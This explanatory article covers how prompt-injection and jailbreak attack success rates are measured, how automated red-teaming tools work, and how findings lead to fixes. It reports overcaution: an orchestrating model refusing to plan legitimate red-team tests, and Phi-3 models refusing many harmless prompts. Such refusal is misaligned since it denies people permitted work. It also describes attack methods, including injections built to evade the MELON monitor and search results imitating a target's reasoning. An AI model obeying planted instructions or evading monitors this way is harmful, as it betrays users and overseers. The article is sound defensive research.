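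The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are an independent sample of browser tasks, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved, because attacks could still succeed in about one of every 50 tasks.

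The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. Three hundred injections written in English give no upper bound for injections in Japanese or in an image. If all 300 are variations on one idea, they amount to far fewer than 300 independent attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test with no failures provides, using AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, as her example. A result of no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, but only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. A benchmark of this size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

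Kaur also argues that a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones. A single failure of that attack is as much evidence of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 fixed prompts that would each expose an unsafe model 0.1% of the time. If the attack works 90% of the time on both, its failure is no evidence either way. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a team should try its attacks on a model known to be weak and on one known to be strong.

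### Attackers who change their attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or generic attack software. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

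In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the promising prompts to write the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injections, the rates were 2% and 96%. PIGuard, a separate classifier, did best of the four detectors tested but still let through 71% of attacks.

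MELON, a more sophisticated defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search attack beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. Given that knowledge, the program soon found injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

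Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the entrants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one program was competing against hundreds of people. But a developer that tested only with the program would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

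Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the attacker could break a defence at all, not how much effort it would take. Few real attackers may go to so much trouble, and a filter that forces an attacker to make a thousand attempts instead of one may well protect a small online shop. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their attack success rates are therefore strong evidence that these defences aren't robust, but only weak evidence that they are worthless. Readers also can't use the rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to the next.

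*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with an existing injection and then with up to 64 attempts per task, during which it rewrote the injection. The table shows four of the agents. Some injections were meant only to change the agent's answer, while others were meant to make it change something in an application.

| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 adaptive attempts | Adaptive, changing an answer | Adaptive, changing an application |
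|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but it is about twice as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A buyer who chose based on the original injections alone would pick the wrong model for any setting where attackers can keep trying.

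The extra attempts explain only part of GPT-5.5's rise. At its original rate, 64 independent attempts would give a total of about 27%, so rewriting the injections must have added a good deal. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives about 73%, far more than the 31% measured. The attacks on Sonnet 5 probably succeeded quickly on a few tasks and failed on most of the others.

### When the judge makes mistakes

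Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack worked. With thousands of attempts, this is usually a program or another model, which researchers call the judge. Suppose attacks really succeed 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 3% of the failures. The recorded rate is then

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 1.8% + 2.9% ≈ 4.7%.

The judge's errors more than double the measured attack success rate, and over 60% of the recorded successes are false. Real successes are rare, so false positives outnumber them, as they do in a search for rare bugs.

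Some judges are much worse than this. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful request, and the judge counted them as successes because it matched the quoted phrase. The paper estimates that the default judges in most such programs, which look for telltale wording, catch about 90% of successes and wrongly flag about 30% of failures as successes. If the true success rate were 2%, such a judge would record a rate of about 31%.

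Repeated attempts can inflate an attack success rate, because the judge gets more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If a judge has a 3% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. A test that stops at the first flagged reply will then count the goal as achieved, even though the model did nothing harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that seemed best, which tries many variations of a prompt, had the lowest success rate after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

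A judge's errors can also skew comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, it records a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. In practice, two common judges often mistook a harmless way that Claude 2.1 responded for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

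Researchers can correct for the judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a set of replies that people have labelled, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does much the same. In the first example, the team would subtract the 3% false-alarm rate from the recorded 4.7% and divide by 87%, the difference between 90% and 3%, which gives the true 2%. But if the team had estimated the false-alarm rate at 4%, the result would have been about 0.9%. When successes are rare, it is often safer to have a person check every reply the judge flags, although this doesn't recover the successes it missed.

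### Rates in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. The table lists prompt-injection rates from several 2026 system cards. Some of these rates are as quoted by VentureBeat, by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and by TechRepublic in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A dash in a column means the rate was given without that detail.

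| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | On |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | – |
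| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 1 | 3.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | 1 | 0.2% | – |

The first four rows are all for Opus 4.6, which would look immune to someone who read only the first row and defenceless to someone who read only the third. The safeguards helped on the graphical interface, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

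OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, not the share that succeeded. The share resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

These attacks come from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so some of the improvement may come from practice against that attacker. OpenAI addressed this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, it counts a model as successful only if the model resists all n attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would face. It ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product.

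An injection attack success rate measures how well a model resists instructions planted in third-party text, not whether it refuses malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, with the production safeguards off. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in Anthropic's agent tests. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Mythos 5.2, whose card Zvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

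### When two rates can be compared

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both have a single-attempt rate of about 0.2%, but this doesn't show that they are equally safe. One figure comes from Gray Swan's benchmark and the other from OpenAI's own tests, which used different attacks and scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5's rate also differed between tests, at 0.5% in the public contest and 4.7% in Gray Swan's benchmark. The benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong, while the contest counted every attempt, including weak ones.

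Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. In practice, the tests need the same goals, attacker effort, harness and judge, except for whatever is being compared.

The attacker's goals should be equally harmful and equally hard to achieve across the tests being compared. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that tried to change an application worked much less often than those that tried to change an answer, so a test with more attempts to change applications would make any of the agents look safer. Some goals aren't harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study by Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts on political activities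 clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answered the other nine would have a high attack success rate on those ten prompts despite doing little wrong.

An attack success rate depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for an older method. But they allowed their own method 392 replies per prompt and the older one only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%.

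Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of retries alone by sending the original 160 prompts, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each prompt 50 times, with a setting that makes replies highly random, and got at least one harmful reply on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not be real. Anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should first show that it does better than sending the original prompt 50 times.

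The harness affects the attack success rate even when the model stays the same. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) hid attacks in a project's setup instructions and ran the same model on an identical repository in Claude Code and in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Code did better on one attack because its harness gives the model a chance to stop before a command runs. Copilot CLI did better on a variant that used an outside web address because its built-in prompt emphasizes security more. A single rate for the model would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two products.

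An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's harness, the framework its agent runs in. The security company Lasso built an attacking agent and varied its framework while keeping the model, prompt, tools and targets the same, according to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026). Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* that the framework could affect the attacker's performance as much as the model did. Two teams that attack the same product with the same model could therefore get quite different rates.

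A judge's error rates may differ between two systems, so using the same judge for both isn't enough to make their attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to publish those error rates separately for each model and attack method.

By these standards, the Gray Swan rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much more comparable than the two 0.2% figures. Both rates come from the same benchmark, with 15 attempts each, and slightly uneven judging could not explain a difference as large as 2% versus 20%. However, they were measured in Gray Swan's scenarios, not in the harnesses that customers use.

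Safety scores in a developer's old and new cards may not be comparable. OpenAI warns in its card for Astra that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare Astra's safety scores with those in earlier cards. It therefore lists scores for some older models beside Astra's, and these are a better basis for judging whether Astra has improved.

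## Automated red teaming

Some tests need thousands of attack attempts, far more than a small team can write by hand. Automated red teaming uses software to make the attempts and sometimes to select them.

### Three degrees of automation

Suppose a red team wants to know whether a stranger can get an email assistant to leak private mail. The simplest tool works through a fixed list of attacks. It might send the assistant 500 emails containing known prompt injections and record which ones succeed. If one fails, the tool sends the next without adapting it to the assistant's reply.

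A more advanced tool uses an attacker model that rewrites the attack after each reply. If the assistant answers that it doesn't take instructions from emails, the attacker model might next disguise the instruction as part of a meeting invitation.

In the most automated form of red teaming, an agent plans the whole assessment. The team describes its concern in a sentence or two, and the agent chooses the methods, writes and runs the code, reads the results and decides what to try next.

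| Job | Fixed list | Rewriting model | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm to test for | Person | Person | Person |
| Choosing the method | Person | Person | Agent |
| Writing the prompts | Usually a person, in advance | Model | Model |
| Responding to a failure | Next prompt on the list | Revised prompt | Revised prompt or another method |
| Judging the result | Program or model | Usually a model | Model, sometimes with human review |

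All of these tools repeat the same loop. Someone sets a goal, the tool sends an attack to the target, a judge scores the reply, and the tool records the attempt. A rewriting model or a planning agent uses that record to choose its next attempt.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes three widely used open-source tools that run this loop. With Microsoft's PyRIT, an operator picks an attack strategy, converters that change the form of a prompt (for example, by translating or encoding it), and a scorer that gives a yes-or-no answer or a rating. PyRIT also handles images, audio and video. NVIDIA's scanner, garak, is the closest of the three to a fixed list. It has dozens of categories of probes for weaknesses such as prompt injection and invented facts, and detectors that check the replies. Promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration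 file, so a team can easily rerun them after changing its product.

In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method that PyRIT supports, an attacker model writes several versions of an attack, and a judge model scores how close each one came to the goal. The program drops the weakest versions, and the attacker model writes variations on the best. Another method, Crescendo, spreads the attack over a conversation that starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request.

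Revising an attack seems to work better than starting over each time. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), found that with the same number of queries to the target, the attacker succeeded more often when it could read each response and revise its attack than when it made independent attempts. The difference was larger when it had many queries.

### 674 attacks in about three hours

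Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers tested a planning agent built by their employer, the security company Dreadnode, on Meta's Llama Scout model, using 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a graph-based method similar to TAP. It sent some prompts unaltered and changed others in one of four ways, such as putting the request into a role-play. In about three hours it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%.

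The 85% figure is probably too high. It matches the 573 attacks that Dreadnode's platform recorded as findings, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. That leaves 152 findings that weren't jailbreaks. The platform rated exactly 152 findings low in severity, so it seems to have counted 152 refusals as successes. The paper also gives rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three methods. These can't average to 85%, so they must be based on something else, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

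The target was also fairly easy. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that success against it is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The agent used only three of its more than 45 attack methods and four of its more than 450 ways to alter a prompt. Dheekonda and colleagues say a comprehensive assessment takes days. They claim the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but no expert team did the same assessment by hand for comparison.

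Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he hadn't coordinated with Meta before publishing the model's answers, which included malicious code and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. He said the work was mainly for awareness and research. Meta can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, but with advance notice it could have warned those users.

Dheekonda also said that the orchestrating model sometimes refused to plan legitimate tests because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Models with stronger safety training refuse to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons, so Dreadnode used one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models as both the attacker and the judge. These refusals may leave the most dangerous subjects untested, and a reader could mistake the missing results for passed tests.

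### Training a model to attack

An attacker model can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions, or developers can train one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software rewards a model for outputs that achieve a goal, which makes similar outputs more likely.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker called RL-Hammer. For each goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, the attacker writes eight injections. Software places each one in tool output that the target model reads, then checks whether the target took the intended action with the right details. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

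The training then compares each injection with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight injections succeed, the mean reward is 0.25. A is about 1.7 for the two successes and −0.6 for the six failures, so the attacker becomes more likely to write injections like the successful ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing.

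This is a serious problem against well-defended targets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of attempts contain no successes. The basic method succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but almost never against models with defences.

Wen and colleagues solved this by training the attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, giving it partial reward for breaking only one. An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded 98% of the time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses the same problem by training the attacker against a sequence of targets. Every stage uses the same existing training algorithm, PISmith, and only the target changes.

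OpenAI trained GPT-Red and its defenders at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. An attack scores zero if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing a part of a search tool that a real attacker couldn't control. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find better attacks to keep earning rewards.

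### Why attackers repeat one trick

RL-Hammer's basic reward is the same for a new attack as for one the attacker has used repeatedly. Once the attacker finds wording that works, it can keep earning the reward by reusing it, whereas new wording will probably fail.

Wen and colleagues found that their attacker models often settled on a universal template. One put the same polite sentences around any goal, which a person could have done without the model. When the researchers added a reward for variety, the attackers often earned it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, because the reward measured differences in the text and not in the method of attack.

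*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects evidence of the same problem elsewhere. GPT-Red fell back on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, which helps explain why OpenAI uses a varied population of defenders. In a test called ASPIRE, the search method with the higher success rate found fewer distinct vulnerabilities. The method that kept exploiting what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while the one that explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

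Even an adaptive attacker can miss a technique that works. In Google's tests, a general adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to faking conversation turns, it succeeded in 64%.

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a tool that works through a published list of 132 variants of 34 injection techniques. It writes an injection for each variant, then revises the ones that fail. Against one open model, it found a working attack for over 90% of the techniques, while no other tool they tested exceeded 65%. Another tool, CtH, broke more of the test scenarios, so a team may have to choose between breaking many scenarios and finding many kinds of weakness. AutoPI also can't deliberately test a technique that isn't on its list.

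### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

OpenAI and Google both use automated attackers to harden their products, so repetition could matter for defence as well as for testing. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined this with two attack tools, RL-Hammer and one based on PISmith. Each tool attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training either copy. The worst case is the highest success rate among those three.

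| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst-case hijacking after training | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

PISmith was the stronger attacker, but its attacks produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues think this is probably because most of its extra attacks repeated the same few techniques. To check this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, leaving out details of the task, and condensed the descriptions into a list of techniques. They then measured how well each tool's list accounted for attacks from an unseen family. Both tools' scores stopped improving early in training, even as the number of attacks kept growing.

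Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker a bonus for new techniques:

bonus = success × (1 − share of the attack that known techniques explain)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack earns no bonus, however original it is. A successful attack earns a bonus of 0.1 if known techniques explain 90% of it, and 0.8 if they explain 20%. The system rebuilds its list of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by reusing them.

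PIPETTE collected 8,299 working attacks, more than either of the other tools, and the model trained on them had a worst-case rate of 20%. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself, and its contents seem to matter more than its size.

The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is weak evidence because it amounts to only eight tasks. If the two trained models were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The tasks also overlap, since the attacker had the same goal in all ten tasks that used the workplace chat service Slack, and seven of the ten travel tasks also shared a goal. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be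 finding the same prompt injection*, calls the test small and tough.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in three of four comparisons, but three of the four gaps were tiny. On Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence by one task with reinforcement learning and by two with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy recorded correct actions. On Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, they produced the stronger defence by one task.

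The training method mattered more than the attack tool. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same PISmith attacks with supervised fine-tuning, the worst case fell from 19 hijacked tasks to five. But the model completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% after reinforcement learning. To build a better defence, a developer would need to consider the training method as well as the variety of attacks.

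A study cited by Damianakis and Psounis gives some support to the idea that repetitive attacks weaken a defence. After researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He et al. don't claim that lack of variety explains the whole gap in their study, and they haven't checked their measure of variety against human judgement. There is good evidence that trained attackers repeat themselves, but still only weak evidence on how much this harms a defence.

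### Do red teams still need people?

The claim that human testers remain necessary usually covers several jobs, and agents have taken over some of them much more than others.

Agents are already very good at writing attacks for a goal someone else has set. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mulla and colleagues analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But the more skilled participants may have been more likely to automate, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people did better than the automated search, but hundreds of people were competing against one program.

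GPT-Red has probably changed the balance between human and automated red-teamers since then. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, and it found more working attacks than the human red-teamers had. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hadn't trained specially for this work, roughly matched the people even when it could write only a single attack. OpenAI made this comparison itself, but GPT-Red also hijacked a real vending machine run by an AI system, so its skill isn't limited to contest scenarios.

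There is also growing evidence that automated systems can invent attacks. In one simulated attack, GPT-Red wrote a search result that imitated the target model's reasoning. The target treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that leaked data. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's strategies as novel, but they don't report systematically checking whether people had used similar ones before.

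Neither GPT-Red during training nor Dreadnode's agent had to choose what to test. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a goal, a place to insert the attack and rules about what it could change, while Dreadnode's agent took its goals from a ready-made dataset. Microsoft's testers had to look at an unfamiliar product and work out who might get hurt, as when they decided to approach a chatbot as someone who had just lost a loved one. Bullwinkel and colleagues accordingly present PyRIT as an aid to human judgement and creativity, not a replacement for them.

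Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long, subtle plans, deception that depends on context, new exploit chains, and systems with little history of attacks. His view deserves some weight because he helped create PyRIT, and because it runs against his interest in promoting Dreadnode's agent. But he hasn't measured the difference, and newer models are quickly improving at several of these skills.

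Agents can make the first judgements, but people still have to check them. If Dreadnode's platform did count 152 refusals as successes, somebody reading the replies would have noticed. The platform lets a reviewer correct the automated judgements and recalculates the totals. Someone also has to decide which of the platform's 232 critical findings would matter in a particular product. Help Net Security expects this triage to become the valuable human skill as agents take over setting up attacks.

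People also authorise the test and accept whatever risk remains afterwards. They would still need to do both if agents became more capable, because these decisions depend on who is responsible rather than who is better at finding flaws.

An experiment could show whether people are still needed to find flaws. Researchers would give the same unreleased products and the same budget to a team of experts, an agent working alone, and experts working with the agent. None would receive a list of harms to look for. Independent judges who didn't know which group had made each finding would count the distinct serious flaws, since counting successful attacks would favor groups that exploited the same flaw repeatedly. The researchers would also track flaws found after release, to identify any that all three groups had missed.

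If the experts found no serious flaw that the agent had missed in any of 30 products, the claim that people are needed would look doubtful. Researchers could then say with 95% confidence that experts would find such a flaw in fewer than about 10% of similar products. The claim would hold up if the agent kept missing kinds of harm that the experts noticed, even if its attack success rate were far higher than theirs. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating their agent's choice of strategies would require controlled experiments with expert operators, which they haven't run.

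## How a red-team finding becomes an engineering change

A red team's report makes a product safer only after somebody confirms the finding, changes the product and checks that the change works. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft leaves repairs to its product teams, but several of the practitioners in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked systems and proposed repairs. Separating these jobs helps a red team stay independent, but the product team may then have other work to finish before it fixes a problem.

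### One finding, from report to retest

Suppose a red team reports that, in 12 of 50 attempts, an email assistant followed an instruction hidden in a stranger's email and forwarded private messages to the sender.

The product team first repeats the attack with the same wording, model version and settings. It needs the success rate as well as a working example, because otherwise it can't tell whether a later attack failed because of a repair or by chance. If the attack works 24% of the time, 50 failures in a row after a change are very good evidence that the change helped. If it works only 4% of the time, all 50 attempts would fail about 13% of the time even without a repair.

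Next, the team rates the severity. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Both are high here because anyone who knows the user's email address can try the attack, the user doesn't have to click anything, and the attacker could receive the whole mailbox.

Finding the owner can be difficult because several teams could stop this attack. The model's developers could train it to ignore such instructions, or the harness team could make the assistant ask before it forwards anything. For some findings, the model's developers can't help. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the lengths of their tokens. The flaw was in how the services transmitted data, so retraining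 the models wouldn't have fixed it.

After choosing a fix, the team adds a regression test, which engineers rerun after later changes to check that the failure hasn't come back. Microsoft's RAMPART turns red-team findings into such tests. The test for the email assistant should repeat the attack many times. It should also include legitimate requests, such as a colleague asking for a document, because an assistant that ignored every email would resist the attack but be useless.

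Finally, the red team tests the system again, using new attacks as well as the original email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows why repeating the original attack isn't enough. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Google's Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model, and only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. But when the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. They acknowledge that without these new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

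### Five ways to respond

The team that owns the email assistant has five main options. The speeds in the table are judgements about a typical product, not measurements.

| Response | Speed | Side effects | What an adaptive attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Slow, because the new model needs a full round of evaluation | The model may refuse or ignore legitimate requests | Look for wording, or a tool, that the training didn't cover |
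| Add a filter | Fast, because the model stays the same | The filter blocks some harmless mail and adds delay | Rewrite the attack until it passes |
| Restrict permissions | Fast if the harness already has the control, slow if it needs a redesign | The assistant can do less, or interrupts the user more | Misuse whatever the assistant may still do |
| Change or withdraw the feature | Fast to switch off, slower to redesign | Users lose something they wanted | Look for another feature with the same effect |
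| Accept the risk | Immediate | Users bear any losses | Repeat the same attack |

A team can add a filter without changing the model, which makes filters appealing, but they can block harmless text and still miss attacks. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to measure how unlikely a piece of text is, since some automated attacks contain strings of apparent nonsense. They set it to flag 1% of harmless text, which would mean about one false alarm a day for a user who gets 100 emails daily. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time because it used ordinary sentences, even though the researchers had developed it without the filter in place.

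Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences against three attack methods, adapting the attacks to each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, but this doesn't show that the defences were sound. The researchers suspect that some defences only made it harder for the search to detect which attacks were improving. A retest should therefore include the old attacks as well as new ones.

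Removing a feature stops the attacks that depend on it, but attackers may be able to use another feature instead. If the team removes forwarding, an attacker may try the calendar. In one of Google's test scenarios, the attacker shares an event with the user, and a planted instruction makes the assistant write private information into the event's description.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable when fixing the flaw would cause more trouble than leaving it. Anthropic accepted such a risk with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and judged that this reduced security only minimally, because the code the agent runs stays inside.

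Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Anthropic accepted more risk by doing this, since a malicious server would no longer be inside the virtual machine. A team that accepts a risk should record who decided and why, so that colleagues can later tell that the report wasn't simply forgotten.

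### What retraining achieved

Microsoft's development of its Phi-3 language models, released in April 2024, is an early example of repeated attack and repair. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained the models on safety data, compared several versions on benchmarks, and gave the promising ones to the red team. They then used the red team's findings to prepare more training data and repeated the process.

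The red team imitated ordinary users who asked for harmful content directly and more skilled ones who used encodings or published jailbreaks. After several rounds of testing and training, the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts. The same team's reports had guided the training, so the reduction is better evidence that the developers fixed known failures than that the models could resist new attacks.

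The models also refused many harmless requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that may look suspicious.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Meta's Llama 3, 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* presents refusal as a trade-off, because models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Phi-3-medium, so Phi-3-medium was refusing more harmless prompts than its level of safety required.

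Microsoft released the Phi-3.5 models in August 2024. The red team tested one of them in four languages, and it still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four when testers used role-play over several messages. By 2026, Microsoft's red team was reporting mostly on agents, and still found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way to attack them.

Google DeepMind used its own automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The researchers created conversations in which the model used tools and handled private information, then planted attacks that worked in them. For each attack, they generated a safe response that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They trained the model to give such responses and also used reinforcement learning.

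The table shows how often attacks stole a passport number before and after this work. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random-looking tokens.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
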